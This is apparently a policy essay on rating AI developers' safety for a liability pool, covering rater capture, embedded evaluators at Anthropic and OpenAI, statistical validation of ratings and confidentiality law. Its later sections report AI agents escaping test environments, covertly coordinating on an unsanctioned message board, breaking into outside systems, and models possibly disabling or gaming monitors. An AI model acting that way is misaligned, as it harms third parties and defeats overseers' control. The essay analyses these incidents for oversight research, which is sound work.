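Letting AI models assign the grades might not remove the bias that comes from loyalty. Li and colleagues repeated their simulation with language models as reviewers and put some of them in rings. Ring members that used one of DeepSeek's models sabotaged outsiders in 75 percent of the cases where they could, compared with 12 percent for reviewers outside the rings. When the researchers told ring members to care only about their own papers, the rate fell to 39 percent, still more than three times the rate for the other reviewers.

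A more promising approach is to let rivals' engineers collect evidence but not choose the grade. The engineers could report that a company skipped a test or ignored a warning. Permanent staff who work for none of the developers could then check the facts and decide how much they matter. A rival can still exaggerate or leave something out, but a false statement about a particular test is easier to disprove than an unfair grade.

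## Who controls the rater and its standards

Permanent staff can decide grades without loyalty to any one company, but someone still has to appoint them, pay them and write the standard they apply. If the rated companies do all of this, they can influence grades without interfering in individual cases.

A rater, insurer or regulator is captured when those it is meant to judge control it. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services*, describe regulatory capture as a relationship that benefits officials and companies but harms the public. The companies may get lax supervision, and the officials may later get well-paid jobs. In one of their examples, the mortgage company Fannie Mae found jobs for politicians' friends and relatives and persuaded officials to have their staff rewrite critical reports.

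Companies can capture a rater by influencing its standard, budget, appointments or right to publish. Unlike inflation, which misstates how well a company meets the standard, capture can leave every rating accurate.

### Accurate ratings from a captured rater

Suppose six AI developers fund a rater and their executives fill its board. The rater's staff propose that developers test each new model before release to see whether it would try to disable the software that monitors it. The test would delay every release by a month, so the board leaves it out of the standard. Evaluators then grade the six companies honestly against the remaining requirements, and all of them earn the best grade.

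If the standard omitted the test, a second team of inspectors, sent without warning as in Gujarat, would still confirm every grade. The pool would charge all six developers its lowest rate, although none of them had run the test. The second team would catch the mistake if the standard required the test and the rater passed a company that skipped it, but to detect capture, someone has to check what the standard leaves out.

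Something similar happened in offshore drilling. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the American Petroleum Institute (API) wrote many of the US industry's safety standards and was also its main lobbyist. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that API's proposed standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost any operator could meet. The Interior Department had for years adopted API's standards as formal regulations, so their weaknesses became part of federal law. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, federal rules contained no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement.

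API also spent years opposing a rule that would have required every operator to set up a full safety management system. The commission therefore wanted any new safety institute to be separate from API. It recognised API's technical expertise but thought an organisation run by consensus could not force reluctant members to change. It also doubted that the public would trust inspectors who worked for a lobby.

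From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The commission took this as evidence that regulation and safety culture matter. The comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to API.

### INPO's owners

INPO's members can control it in many of the ways that worried the commission about API. Its president answers to a board of senior utility executives, most of them chief executives, who approve INPO's budget every autumn. The companies INPO judges also assess its programmes and performance through industry review groups.

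Because INPO matches industry salaries, its staff don't have to leave for better pay. But some may still hope to work for a utility later, which gives them a reason not to antagonize utilities.

The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The group has also faulted INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and scepticism.

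The best reply to this criticism is that INPO's members suffer from each other's accidents. After Three Mile Island, Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Taylor and Wolak think this limits the scope for capture, especially since the public could get its electricity from other sources. INPO harshly criticized Peach Bottom's managers, which shows that an industry body can act against one of its own members.

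The reply is more convincing about disciplining a careless company than about raising a weak standard. When INPO disciplines one bad operator, the others become safer at little cost, but they all have to pay when it raises the standard.

Suppose a new safety test would cost each of five developers $40 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. The test would cost $200 million a year and prevent an average of $500 million a year in damage. But if the developers' pool pays at most $10 billion and the victims bear the rest, the test saves the pool only $100 million a year, or $20 million per developer. All five would vote against it. If the pool had to pay for the whole accident, each developer would save $100 million a year and vote for the test.

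Nuclear operators could lose much more than their insurance contributions if an accident turned the public against them, so they have better reasons to support a strict standard than the developers in this example. INPO's standards often go beyond federal rules, but it is harder to know whether they would be stricter if the public, which bears the losses above the legal cap, had a say.

### Self-regulation in chemicals and banking

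The chemical industry has a similar reason to care about its collective reputation. In 1985, the year after the disastrous chemical leak in Bhopal, India, the industry launched Responsible Care, a voluntary safety and environmental programme first developed in Canada. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, can expel members that do not comply. But the oil spill commission cites research suggesting that pressure from other executives mattered more than formal penalties.

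That pressure may not have been enough. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members' environmental performance was improving no faster than that of other chemical companies. Their study covers the programme's early years, so it is weak evidence of how well later versions worked.

The largest investment banks had even more control over their own assessments. In 2004 the SEC started a voluntary programme that let them do much of their own risk assessment. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns badly underestimated the risk of their mortgage investments.

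Taylor and Wolak suggest two reasons self-regulation worked better in nuclear power than in finance. Governments regard the financial sector as essential, so banks have less reason to fear that one failure will shut down the whole industry. Regulators also limited what nuclear plants could earn, so plant owners had less to gain from taking risks. AI developers are more like banks in what they stand to gain, since the first company to release a powerful model may earn a great deal from it.

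### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators investigate particular safety questions and do not issue peer safety ratings, but the terms of their work show how much control a developer can keep.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

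The developers chose all these organisations themselves. The table compares three of the arrangements. The terms for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Those for Apollo come mostly from Apollo's statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
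| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Sensitive material in preset categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
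| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether the findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable concerns, but a developer could misuse such a power to exclude a critic.

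### Money and other ties

Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and workspace. METR lists on its website five AI companies that have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

That principle may be hard to apply on a large scale. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses use AI, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that independent evaluation still had no settled system of funding. It has set a target of 15 December for a proposal on how governments could support evaluators, including financially.

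An evaluator can have other ties to a developer. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. An insurer should be wary of relying on an evaluator that the developer might buy.

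Personal ties may also matter. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably rule METR out. Those standards may be too strict for a field with so few experts, but these ties are a good reason not to depend on METR alone.

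### What evaluators can publish

METR's first reports under its new access suggest that Anthropic can keep important evidence from readers without a veto. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

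METR also says Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment. This permission sounds broader than the preset categories in the October announcement. Either the categories cover a great deal, or the assessment had its own terms.

Redactions had mattered less earlier in the year. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

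METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's main conclusion but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's warning thresholds. A completely captured evaluator would probably not have published this.

OpenAI's restrictions are tighter in some respects. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An insurer that covers accidents during internal use would particularly want those results. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

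A developer can limit an assessment before there is anything to redact. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them. By early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers from Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

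### Who can end the arrangement

OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce both end within months, so the company can stop working with either evaluator without dismissing it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid antagonising the company.

METR's access at Anthropic has no such end date, but Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. Although Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, the objection still applies because Anthropic granted the access voluntarily. Ending the arrangement would embarrass Anthropic, and that may protect METR as long as the public is paying attention.

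### Safeguards against capture

Each way of controlling the rater needs its own safeguard. For example, paying the rater from a central fund does not stop the companies from weakening its standard.

| What the companies might control | Possible safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The standard | Outsiders vote on it, and the rater publishes proposals that members reject | The outsiders may know too little to notice a gap |
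| The budget | The pool sets the rater's fee several years ahead | Members may cut the fee when it comes up for renewal |
| Appointments | Senior staff serve fixed terms and must wait before joining a rated company | Most qualified people may already have ties to the industry |
| Access | The rater reports refused requests, and refusals can lower the rating | The company may hide something the rater does not know to request |
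| Publication | An independent arbiter decides on redactions, and insurers see the full report | The public still has to trust the arbiter and the insurers |
| The rater's survival | The pool must give notice and publish its reasons before replacing the rater | Members may control the pool as well |

OpenAI's arrangements already include weaker versions of some of these safeguards. Its protocols for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes to this committee. Transluce calls the committee independent, but the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, so an outside arbiter would offer better protection.

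The US Navy offers a stronger model for protecting the standard itself. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created the SUBSAFE safety programme, which divides responsibility among three groups. Managers in charge of a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved, and a separate safety authority enforces the rules. The Navy had previously lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat, but by 2011 it had lost none that SUBSAFE had certified. The programme also changed training, materials and record-keeping, so the separation of powers explains only part of the improvement.

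A liability pool could let members comment on the standard but give the final decision to people who do not work for them. Members would lose some influence, but their engineers could still take part in the evaluations.

### Insurers as a counterweight

Insurers lose money when they trust an inaccurate rating, so they have good reason to oppose inflated ratings. They are a less reliable defence against a weak standard, because an insurer can profit from a dangerous industry if it charges enough, and may prefer higher premiums to arguing with its customers about safety.

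In the earlier example of a test that costs each of five developers $40 million a year, an insurer that covers only the first $500 million of an accident would save $5 million a year if they all adopted the test. Even if the insurer passed on all of it, each developer would get a discount of only $1 million a year, so the insurer would have to make the test a condition of cover. That would work only if the developers could not easily buy insurance elsewhere.

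Offshore drilling had a similar problem. A 1990 law capped an operator's liability for spill damages at $75 million, excluding cleanup costs, unless the operator was grossly negligent or violated safety rules. Insurers therefore had limited reason to worry about the full damage from the worst spills. After Deepwater Horizon, premiums for deepwater rigs rose by up to 50 percent, according to early reports.

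An insurer's independence also depends on who owns it. NEIL has money at stake and can read INPO's evaluation reports, but it belongs to the same utilities that control INPO. It may press a badly run plant to improve, but its members would have to agree to any standard that raised costs for all of them. Outside reinsurers would be more independent, especially if they covered a large share of the worst losses and could see the full reports and the standards that members had rejected.

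## Whether ratings of safety practice predict harm

An outside reinsurer that can read every report still needs to know whether companies with good ratings cause less harm. Most safety ratings are based on process indicators, which measure a company's safety work, such as its tests, staffing or procedures. Outcome validation means checking the ratings against the accidents, near misses or losses that follow.

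The disasters that would cost a pool most are too rare to validate a rating quickly. Anyone rating nuclear plants or AI developers therefore has to use process indicators, at least at first, and assume that good practice leads to fewer disasters.

The correlation that Trout reports between ANI's rating factor and an INPO index cannot settle the matter, because both could overlook the same danger.

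### How many disasters a test would need

If five AI developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, the chance that none of them causes one in ten years is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 percent. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, it would still be about 36 percent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence of how dangerous the industry was, and no evidence of which developer was safest. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that record would not rule out a yearly risk of almost 6 percent per developer.

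Testing whether a rating predicts disasters is harder still. Suppose a rater divides developers into two equal groups, and the yearly risk of a disaster is 2 percent for each low-rated developer and 1 percent for each high-rated one. About two-thirds of disasters will then happen at low-rated developers, compared with half if the ratings are worthless. Telling these two cases apart is like telling a coin that lands heads two times in three from a fair one, with only one flip per disaster.

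To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, an analyst needs this number of disasters:

D = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2))² ≈ 68

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of success. At an average risk of 1.5 percent per developer per year, 68 disasters would take about 4,500 developer-years, or about 900 years for five developers. A single disaster at a low-rated developer would be very weak evidence for the ratings, because worthless ratings would produce that result half the time.

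A rating that separated companies more sharply would be easier to test. If low-rated developers had a 10 percent yearly risk of disaster and high-rated ones had a 1 percent risk, about nine disasters would be enough to test the rating, but that is still too many to wait for.

### What near misses add

Near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are more common than disasters, so counting them can shorten the test considerably. The table assumes that low-rated developers always have twice as many events as high-rated ones, and that the two groups are equal in size.

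| Event | Yearly rate at high-rated and low-rated developers | Developer-years needed | Years with five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 1% and 2% | About 4,500 | About 900 |
| Serious near miss | 10% and 20% | About 450 | About 90 |
| Minor incident | 1 and 2 | About 45 | About 9 |

Even nine years is a long time for AI developers, whose models and safety methods would change many times before the test was complete.

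The table is also optimistic, because it treats every incident as independent and assumes that companies in the same group are equally risky. One developer may have more incidents than another for reasons unrelated to its rating, such as a different type of customer. Suppose two of the five developers have low ratings. Even if the ratings are worthless, there is a one-in-ten chance that these two will have the highest incident rates. Collecting more incidents would not change those odds, since there would still be only five companies. Following each company as its rating changes would help, although its products and customers would be changing too.

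Near misses are also a misleading guide to disasters if the two have different causes. At BP's refineries, for example, managers measured and rewarded the prevention of everyday injuries more than the prevention of explosions and leaks. In March 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, the US Chemical Safety Board found that most attention had gone to the injury rate, while the refinery's safety culture and its control of hazardous processes had serious deficiencies. BP later reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999, a period that included the explosion.

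BP's error was to watch the wrong outcome, because an injury rate is an outcome rather than a process indicator. Workers can get much better at avoiding slips and sprains while the equipment around them decays. BP had aimed to cut budgets by 25 percent in 1999 and again in 2005, even though much of the refinery was in disrepair.

There were other warning signs at Texas City, including 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion. The equipment that caused the blast was a 1950s type that many companies had abandoned long ago. It had already had several serious releases by 2002, when BP considered removing it but kept it, partly because of the cost. A rater that tracked those releases would have learned more about the risk of an explosion than one that tracked sprains. The choice of indicator looks easier in hindsight than it was, but a near miss is clearly more informative when it involves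 the same hazard as the disaster.

### The nuclear record

*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), collects the evidence that operators like to cite. In 1980 the median reactor had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns, which happen when a plant's safety systems detect something abnormal. In 2000 the median was zero for the third year in a row. Over the same period, the median capability factor, roughly the share of its maximum output that a plant could produce, rose from 62.7 to 91.1 percent.

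Improvement continued after 2000. By the end of 2018, workers' collective radiation dose and the industrial accident rate had each fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels. The weaker plants improved too, and those at the lower quartile now score better on INPO's combined performance index than the median plant did in 2006.

These are large gains, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. NEI also credits the utilities' safety culture, the NRC and regulation that concentrates on the most serious risks. Every US operator belonged to INPO, so there are no similar American plants outside it to compare. Operators also had their own financial reasons to avoid shutdowns.

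Even if INPO deserved all the credit, its grades might not predict anything. INPO could have improved every plant through training and shared experience while grading them inaccurately. To test the grades, an analyst would have to check whether plants graded 3 had more shutdowns than plants graded 1. The analyst would have to count only shutdowns after each evaluation, because evaluators knew about the earlier ones and may have considered them when grading.

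This test would have been fairly easy in the early 1980s, when a handful of reactors could produce dozens of automatic shutdowns a year. It is much harder now that a typical reactor has none, because as an industry becomes safer, it produces less of the data needed to validate its ratings.

NEI also reports that, according to the NRC's risk models, the risk at a range of representative plants has fallen by a factor of three to seven. The models calculate this from equipment reliability and the frequency of disruptions, so the result is a useful estimate of what improvements in those figures imply for safety, but it is not an independent check against actual meltdowns.

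### Two failures at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is the clearest case of a management inspection that missed a serious danger. According to GAO, the NRC identified a possible weakness in 1979 in the plant's feedwater system, which supplies water that carries heat away from the reactor. The NRC recommended a third auxiliary pump but gave the owner time to study alternatives, such as better procedures and controls.

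In July and August 1984, an NRC management inspection team visited the plant. In 1985, before the owner had installed the pump, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the feedwater system. NRC staff told GAO that their inspection programme had focused on management controls and had not detected the potential for such extensive failures.

The NRC then adopted hardware inspections, which follow a single safety system through its design, installation and testing. If inspectors find a fault, they look for the management failure behind it. The older method used the quality of the management to infer the likely condition of the plant.

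The NRC carried out the inspection, but INPO's evaluations were similar, so the failure is a warning about them too. One failure cannot show how often such inspections are wrong, but it does suggest that specific process indicators may be more useful than general ones. The NRC had known about the pump for years, so a rater that counted overdue safety repairs would have had a reason to lower the plant's rating, whatever it thought of the managers.

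In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. In one place, only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure. The corrosion had been developing for years, so INPO's earlier grades for the plant would help test whether its evaluators could recognise a plant in trouble. But the grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot readily check them.

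### Ratings of AI developers

Several organisations already assess frontier AI developers or have proposed ways to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies public letter grades. SaferAI, a research non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks, which explain how each company will manage severe risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. METR has reviewed a developer's own risk assessment, most relevantly in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

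| Assessment | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Nine companies' safety practices, on 37 indicators | Public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a company survey |
| SaferAI's ratings, July 2026 | How companies plan to identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks | Published safety frameworks |
| AI Assurance Levels, proposed January 2026 | How much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve | More non-public information at higher levels |
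| METR's review, October 2026 | Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low | Anthropic's internal risk report |

None of these is a peer safety rating, and there seems to be no published test of any of them against later incidents.

### The AI Safety Index and SaferAI

Seven experts from universities and non-profits grade companies for the index, from A to F in six domains. Each expert covers only some of the domains and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute then averages the grades. In the July edition, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

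Five of the nine companies answered the survey. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It also keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so an insurer cannot tell whether the panel agreed that a company deserved a C or split between a B and a D.

Some of the indicators would be more useful to an insurer than others. Ten of the 37 concern openness, including whether a company signed the EU's code of practice and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. The public may learn something about a company's attitude from these, but they are only loosely connected to the cost of its accidents. Because the overall grade averages the six domains, openness counts as much as risk assessment. In the risk assessment domain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+, so a pool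 that used only this grade would apply the same modifier to all three.

The latest edition added an indicator for major safety incidents and how companies responded to them. Past incidents are sensible evidence for a rating, but an index that counts a company's accidents will naturally agree with its accident record. A fair test therefore has to use incidents that the experts did not know about. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, which makes later tests easier.

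SaferAI rates companies' plans, and a company could write an excellent framework and then ignore it, or weaken it before the danger arrives. The AI Safety Index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they approach dangerous thresholds. The Index's experts do their own scoring of safety frameworks, but they use SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so agreement between the two ratings would prove little.

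### Assurance levels and METR's reviews

An assurance level describes how well supported an audit's conclusions are, not how safe the developer is. An auditor could be very confident that a company was dangerous, or conclude from thin evidence that it was safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats the first level as the best of current practice and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

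A liability pool could use the levels to decide how much a rating should affect the price. A good rating from a first-level audit might earn a small discount, and the same rating from a second-level audit a larger one. To validate the levels, analysts would need to check whether second-level audits later turn out to be wrong less often than first-level ones. There have been too few audits so far to do this. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that a company's systems can change so fast that some conclusions become misleading within days or weeks, which is a problem for a pool that sets prices once a year.

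METR's October review assessed an argument instead of assigning a grade. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about the danger that the company's models will pursue unintended aims. For example, it argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm if the models misbehaved.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. A premium discount for good safeguards would therefore reward Anthropic for something that was not the main reason the risk was low, and the risk could rise quickly when the company built a more capable model.

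The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. METR thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker, so a rater who saw only that version might have rated Anthropic too generously.

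With more access, METR found problems elsewhere in the same report. Using extensive internal data, it concluded in November that Anthropic had understated how much its research was accelerating. METR's May review of the February edition had already found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

These reviews test whether a company's evidence supports its claims, which is valuable but doesn't show whether the reviews predict harm. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that others could clearly verify or disprove.

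Anthropic has also changed its ratings of its own models. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its estimate of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. A rater who checked only whether Anthropic had such a classifier would have missed the problem throughout those months.

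### What the incidents of 2026 could show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. That month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and it later found a fourth.

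The two companies with the best grades in the AI Safety Index had some of the year's most prominent incidents. OpenAI even led the index in risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of evaluations. At face value, better grades seem to predict more incidents.

A high incident count does not necessarily mean that a company's safety practice is poor. A company that runs more cybersecurity evaluations gives its models more opportunities to escape from the test environment. It may also find incidents that a less careful company would miss, and disclose incidents that a more secretive company would hide. Incident counts therefore depend on how dangerous a company's models are, how much it tests them, how well it detects incidents and how openly it reports them, and good safety practice can increase the last three.

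Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the number of incidents found depends on the search. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed some that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

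The incident rate depends just as heavily on the denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in about 120 million. Many of the 481 million transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to reach an outside system, so the second figure is not a fair measure of its behaviour. A pool would need every developer to count the same kind of opportunity, such as evaluations in which a model could reach the internet.

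The incidents were not independent either. All four happened in evaluations from the same outside partner, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Because the four incidents shared a cause, they count as closer to one than to four in the coin-toss calculation. The Hugging Face attack is also hard to count, because an analyst could treat it as one incident or as 700.

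Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company discovered it only after the index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The experts could not have taken it into account, so it is a partial test of whether they recognised weak controls, but not of whether their grades predict future incidents. The Hugging Face attack happened after 3 June, so it is a better test of prediction, but it is only one event.

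A pool could make future incidents more informative by requiring developers to search for them in the same way and letting outsiders repeat part of the search. It would also need a common severity scale. In a June progress report, METR (2026) plotted incidents by how deceptive the AI agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended. Such a scale could distinguish an agent that entered the wrong system by mistake from one that broke in and hid the evidence. The scale would still need a measure of potential damage, which matters more to an insurer than the agent's conduct.

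The rater would also have to state what its grades predict. A C+ does not imply a particular number of incidents, so almost any record could be consistent with it. If the rater gave a company a 20 percent chance of serious unauthorised access within a year, the pool could compare many such forecasts with what happened. With five developers this would take years, but the pool should be able to detect persistent overconfidence long before 68 disasters had occurred.

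Inspectors could get results much sooner by secretly inserting examples of misbehaviour into a company's records and counting how many its monitoring catches. If one company's monitoring catches 90 percent and another's catches 60 percent, about 32 examples at each company would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This would show which monitoring worked better on those examples, but not how much a better score reduces the chance of a disaster.

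Such tests would need to change often. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the benchmarks for good behaviour. A monitoring system could have the same problem if its designers knew which examples to expect.

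## Confidential ratings in court

A candid safety evaluation, such as a test of how much misbehaviour a company's monitoring misses, leaves a written record of the company's weaknesses. If the company later has an accident, the people it harmed will want that record, because it could prove that someone had warned the company. But employees may tell evaluators less, and evaluators may write less, if they expect an injured person's lawyer to read the report.

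### Three kinds of protection

Suppose a rater gives an AI developer a 4 on INPO's scale, the second-worst grade. The rater warns in its report that the company's agents can reach the internet during tests. A year later, an agent reaches the internet during a test and shuts down a hospital's computers. Several patients are hurt and sue the developer.

A confidentiality contract between the rater and the developer would let either sue the other for publishing the report. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but an exemption could allow an agency to withhold its copy of the report. During the stage of a lawsuit called discovery, each side can compel the other to hand over relevant documents, unless a privilege gives the other side a legal right to refuse.

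| Who wants the report | Contract | FOIA exemption | Privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist who asks one of the rater's employees | Forbids the employee to share it | No effect | No effect |
| A journalist who requests a federal agency's copy | Cannot override FOIA | Lets the agency refuse | Might support a refusal |
| The patients' lawyers, who demand the developer's copy | Does not stop them | Does not stop them | Lets the developer refuse |

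A developer whose report is protected by a contract and a FOIA exemption, but not by a privilege, would therefore probably have to give it to the patients. The judge could issue a protective order that let the patients' lawyers read the report but kept it from the public.

The NRC's agreement with INPO has the same limits. The agency promises its "best efforts" to protect INPO's documents, but its staff told GAO that they would release a report in their possession if FOIA or another law required it. Under the 2007 version, if the law requires the NRC to disclose a plant's performance data, the agency will give INPO as much warning as it can so that INPO can protect its interests.

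Confidential findings could also be disclosed when a plant applied for a licence. The boards that heard disputes over operating licences generally considered only the issues the opposing parties had raised. According to GAO, an owner had to tell the board about any INPO finding that was relevant and material to one of those issues. INPO was not a party and had no such duty, but a party could subpoena it. This rule may have led to very little disclosure. NRC staff knew of no case in which a safety issue from an INPO report had come before a board, and they admitted that inspectors who read the reports might not know which issues were in dispute.

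### Requests to the government

The leading case on INPO's reports began in 1984, when an advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for INPO's analyses of events at nuclear plants. Because of these private warnings, the NRC sometimes did not issue its own notices. INPO had supplied the analyses voluntarily, on condition that the NRC would not release them without INPO's consent. A trial court ruled for the NRC twice, and appeals judges reversed it both times, the second time in 1991, according to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1991).

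The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992) and sided with the NRC by seven votes to four. FOIA exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. Since 1974 the court had counted information as confidential only if its release would probably make such information harder for the government to obtain, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The court kept that test for information that people have to supply, but exempted information supplied voluntarily if the supplier would not customarily make it public.

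INPO had sent the reports to all its members and some other companies in the industry, yet they still counted as confidential. A pool could probably share ratings among its members on similar terms without losing the exemption.

The case was about reports on events, not graded evaluations of plants. The same reasoning would probably protect evaluations too, but the NRC has rarely had to test this. Its inspectors read evaluations at the plant and don't keep copies, so the agency has little to release.

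In 2019 the Supreme Court extended the protection in a case about food stamps. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the government how much each grocery store took in from the programme. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), six justices held that commercial information is confidential at least where the owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. They abandoned the competitive harm test and did not decide whether the government's promise is necessary. The other three justices would also have required that release cause the owner genuine economic harm, not just embarrassment.

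The public would therefore probably not see AI developers' ratings even if a law forced developers to send them to a federal agency, provided that the developers kept them private and the agency promised secrecy. Under the dissenters' test, a developer would have to show that disclosing its grade could cost it money, which should not be difficult for a developer with a 4.

The NRC still relies on this exemption. Four months after the Argus Leader decision, it withheld a set of INPO reports in full after asking INPO whether it considered them confidential (NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2019)). The NRC had also withheld these records when the same person requested them years earlier.

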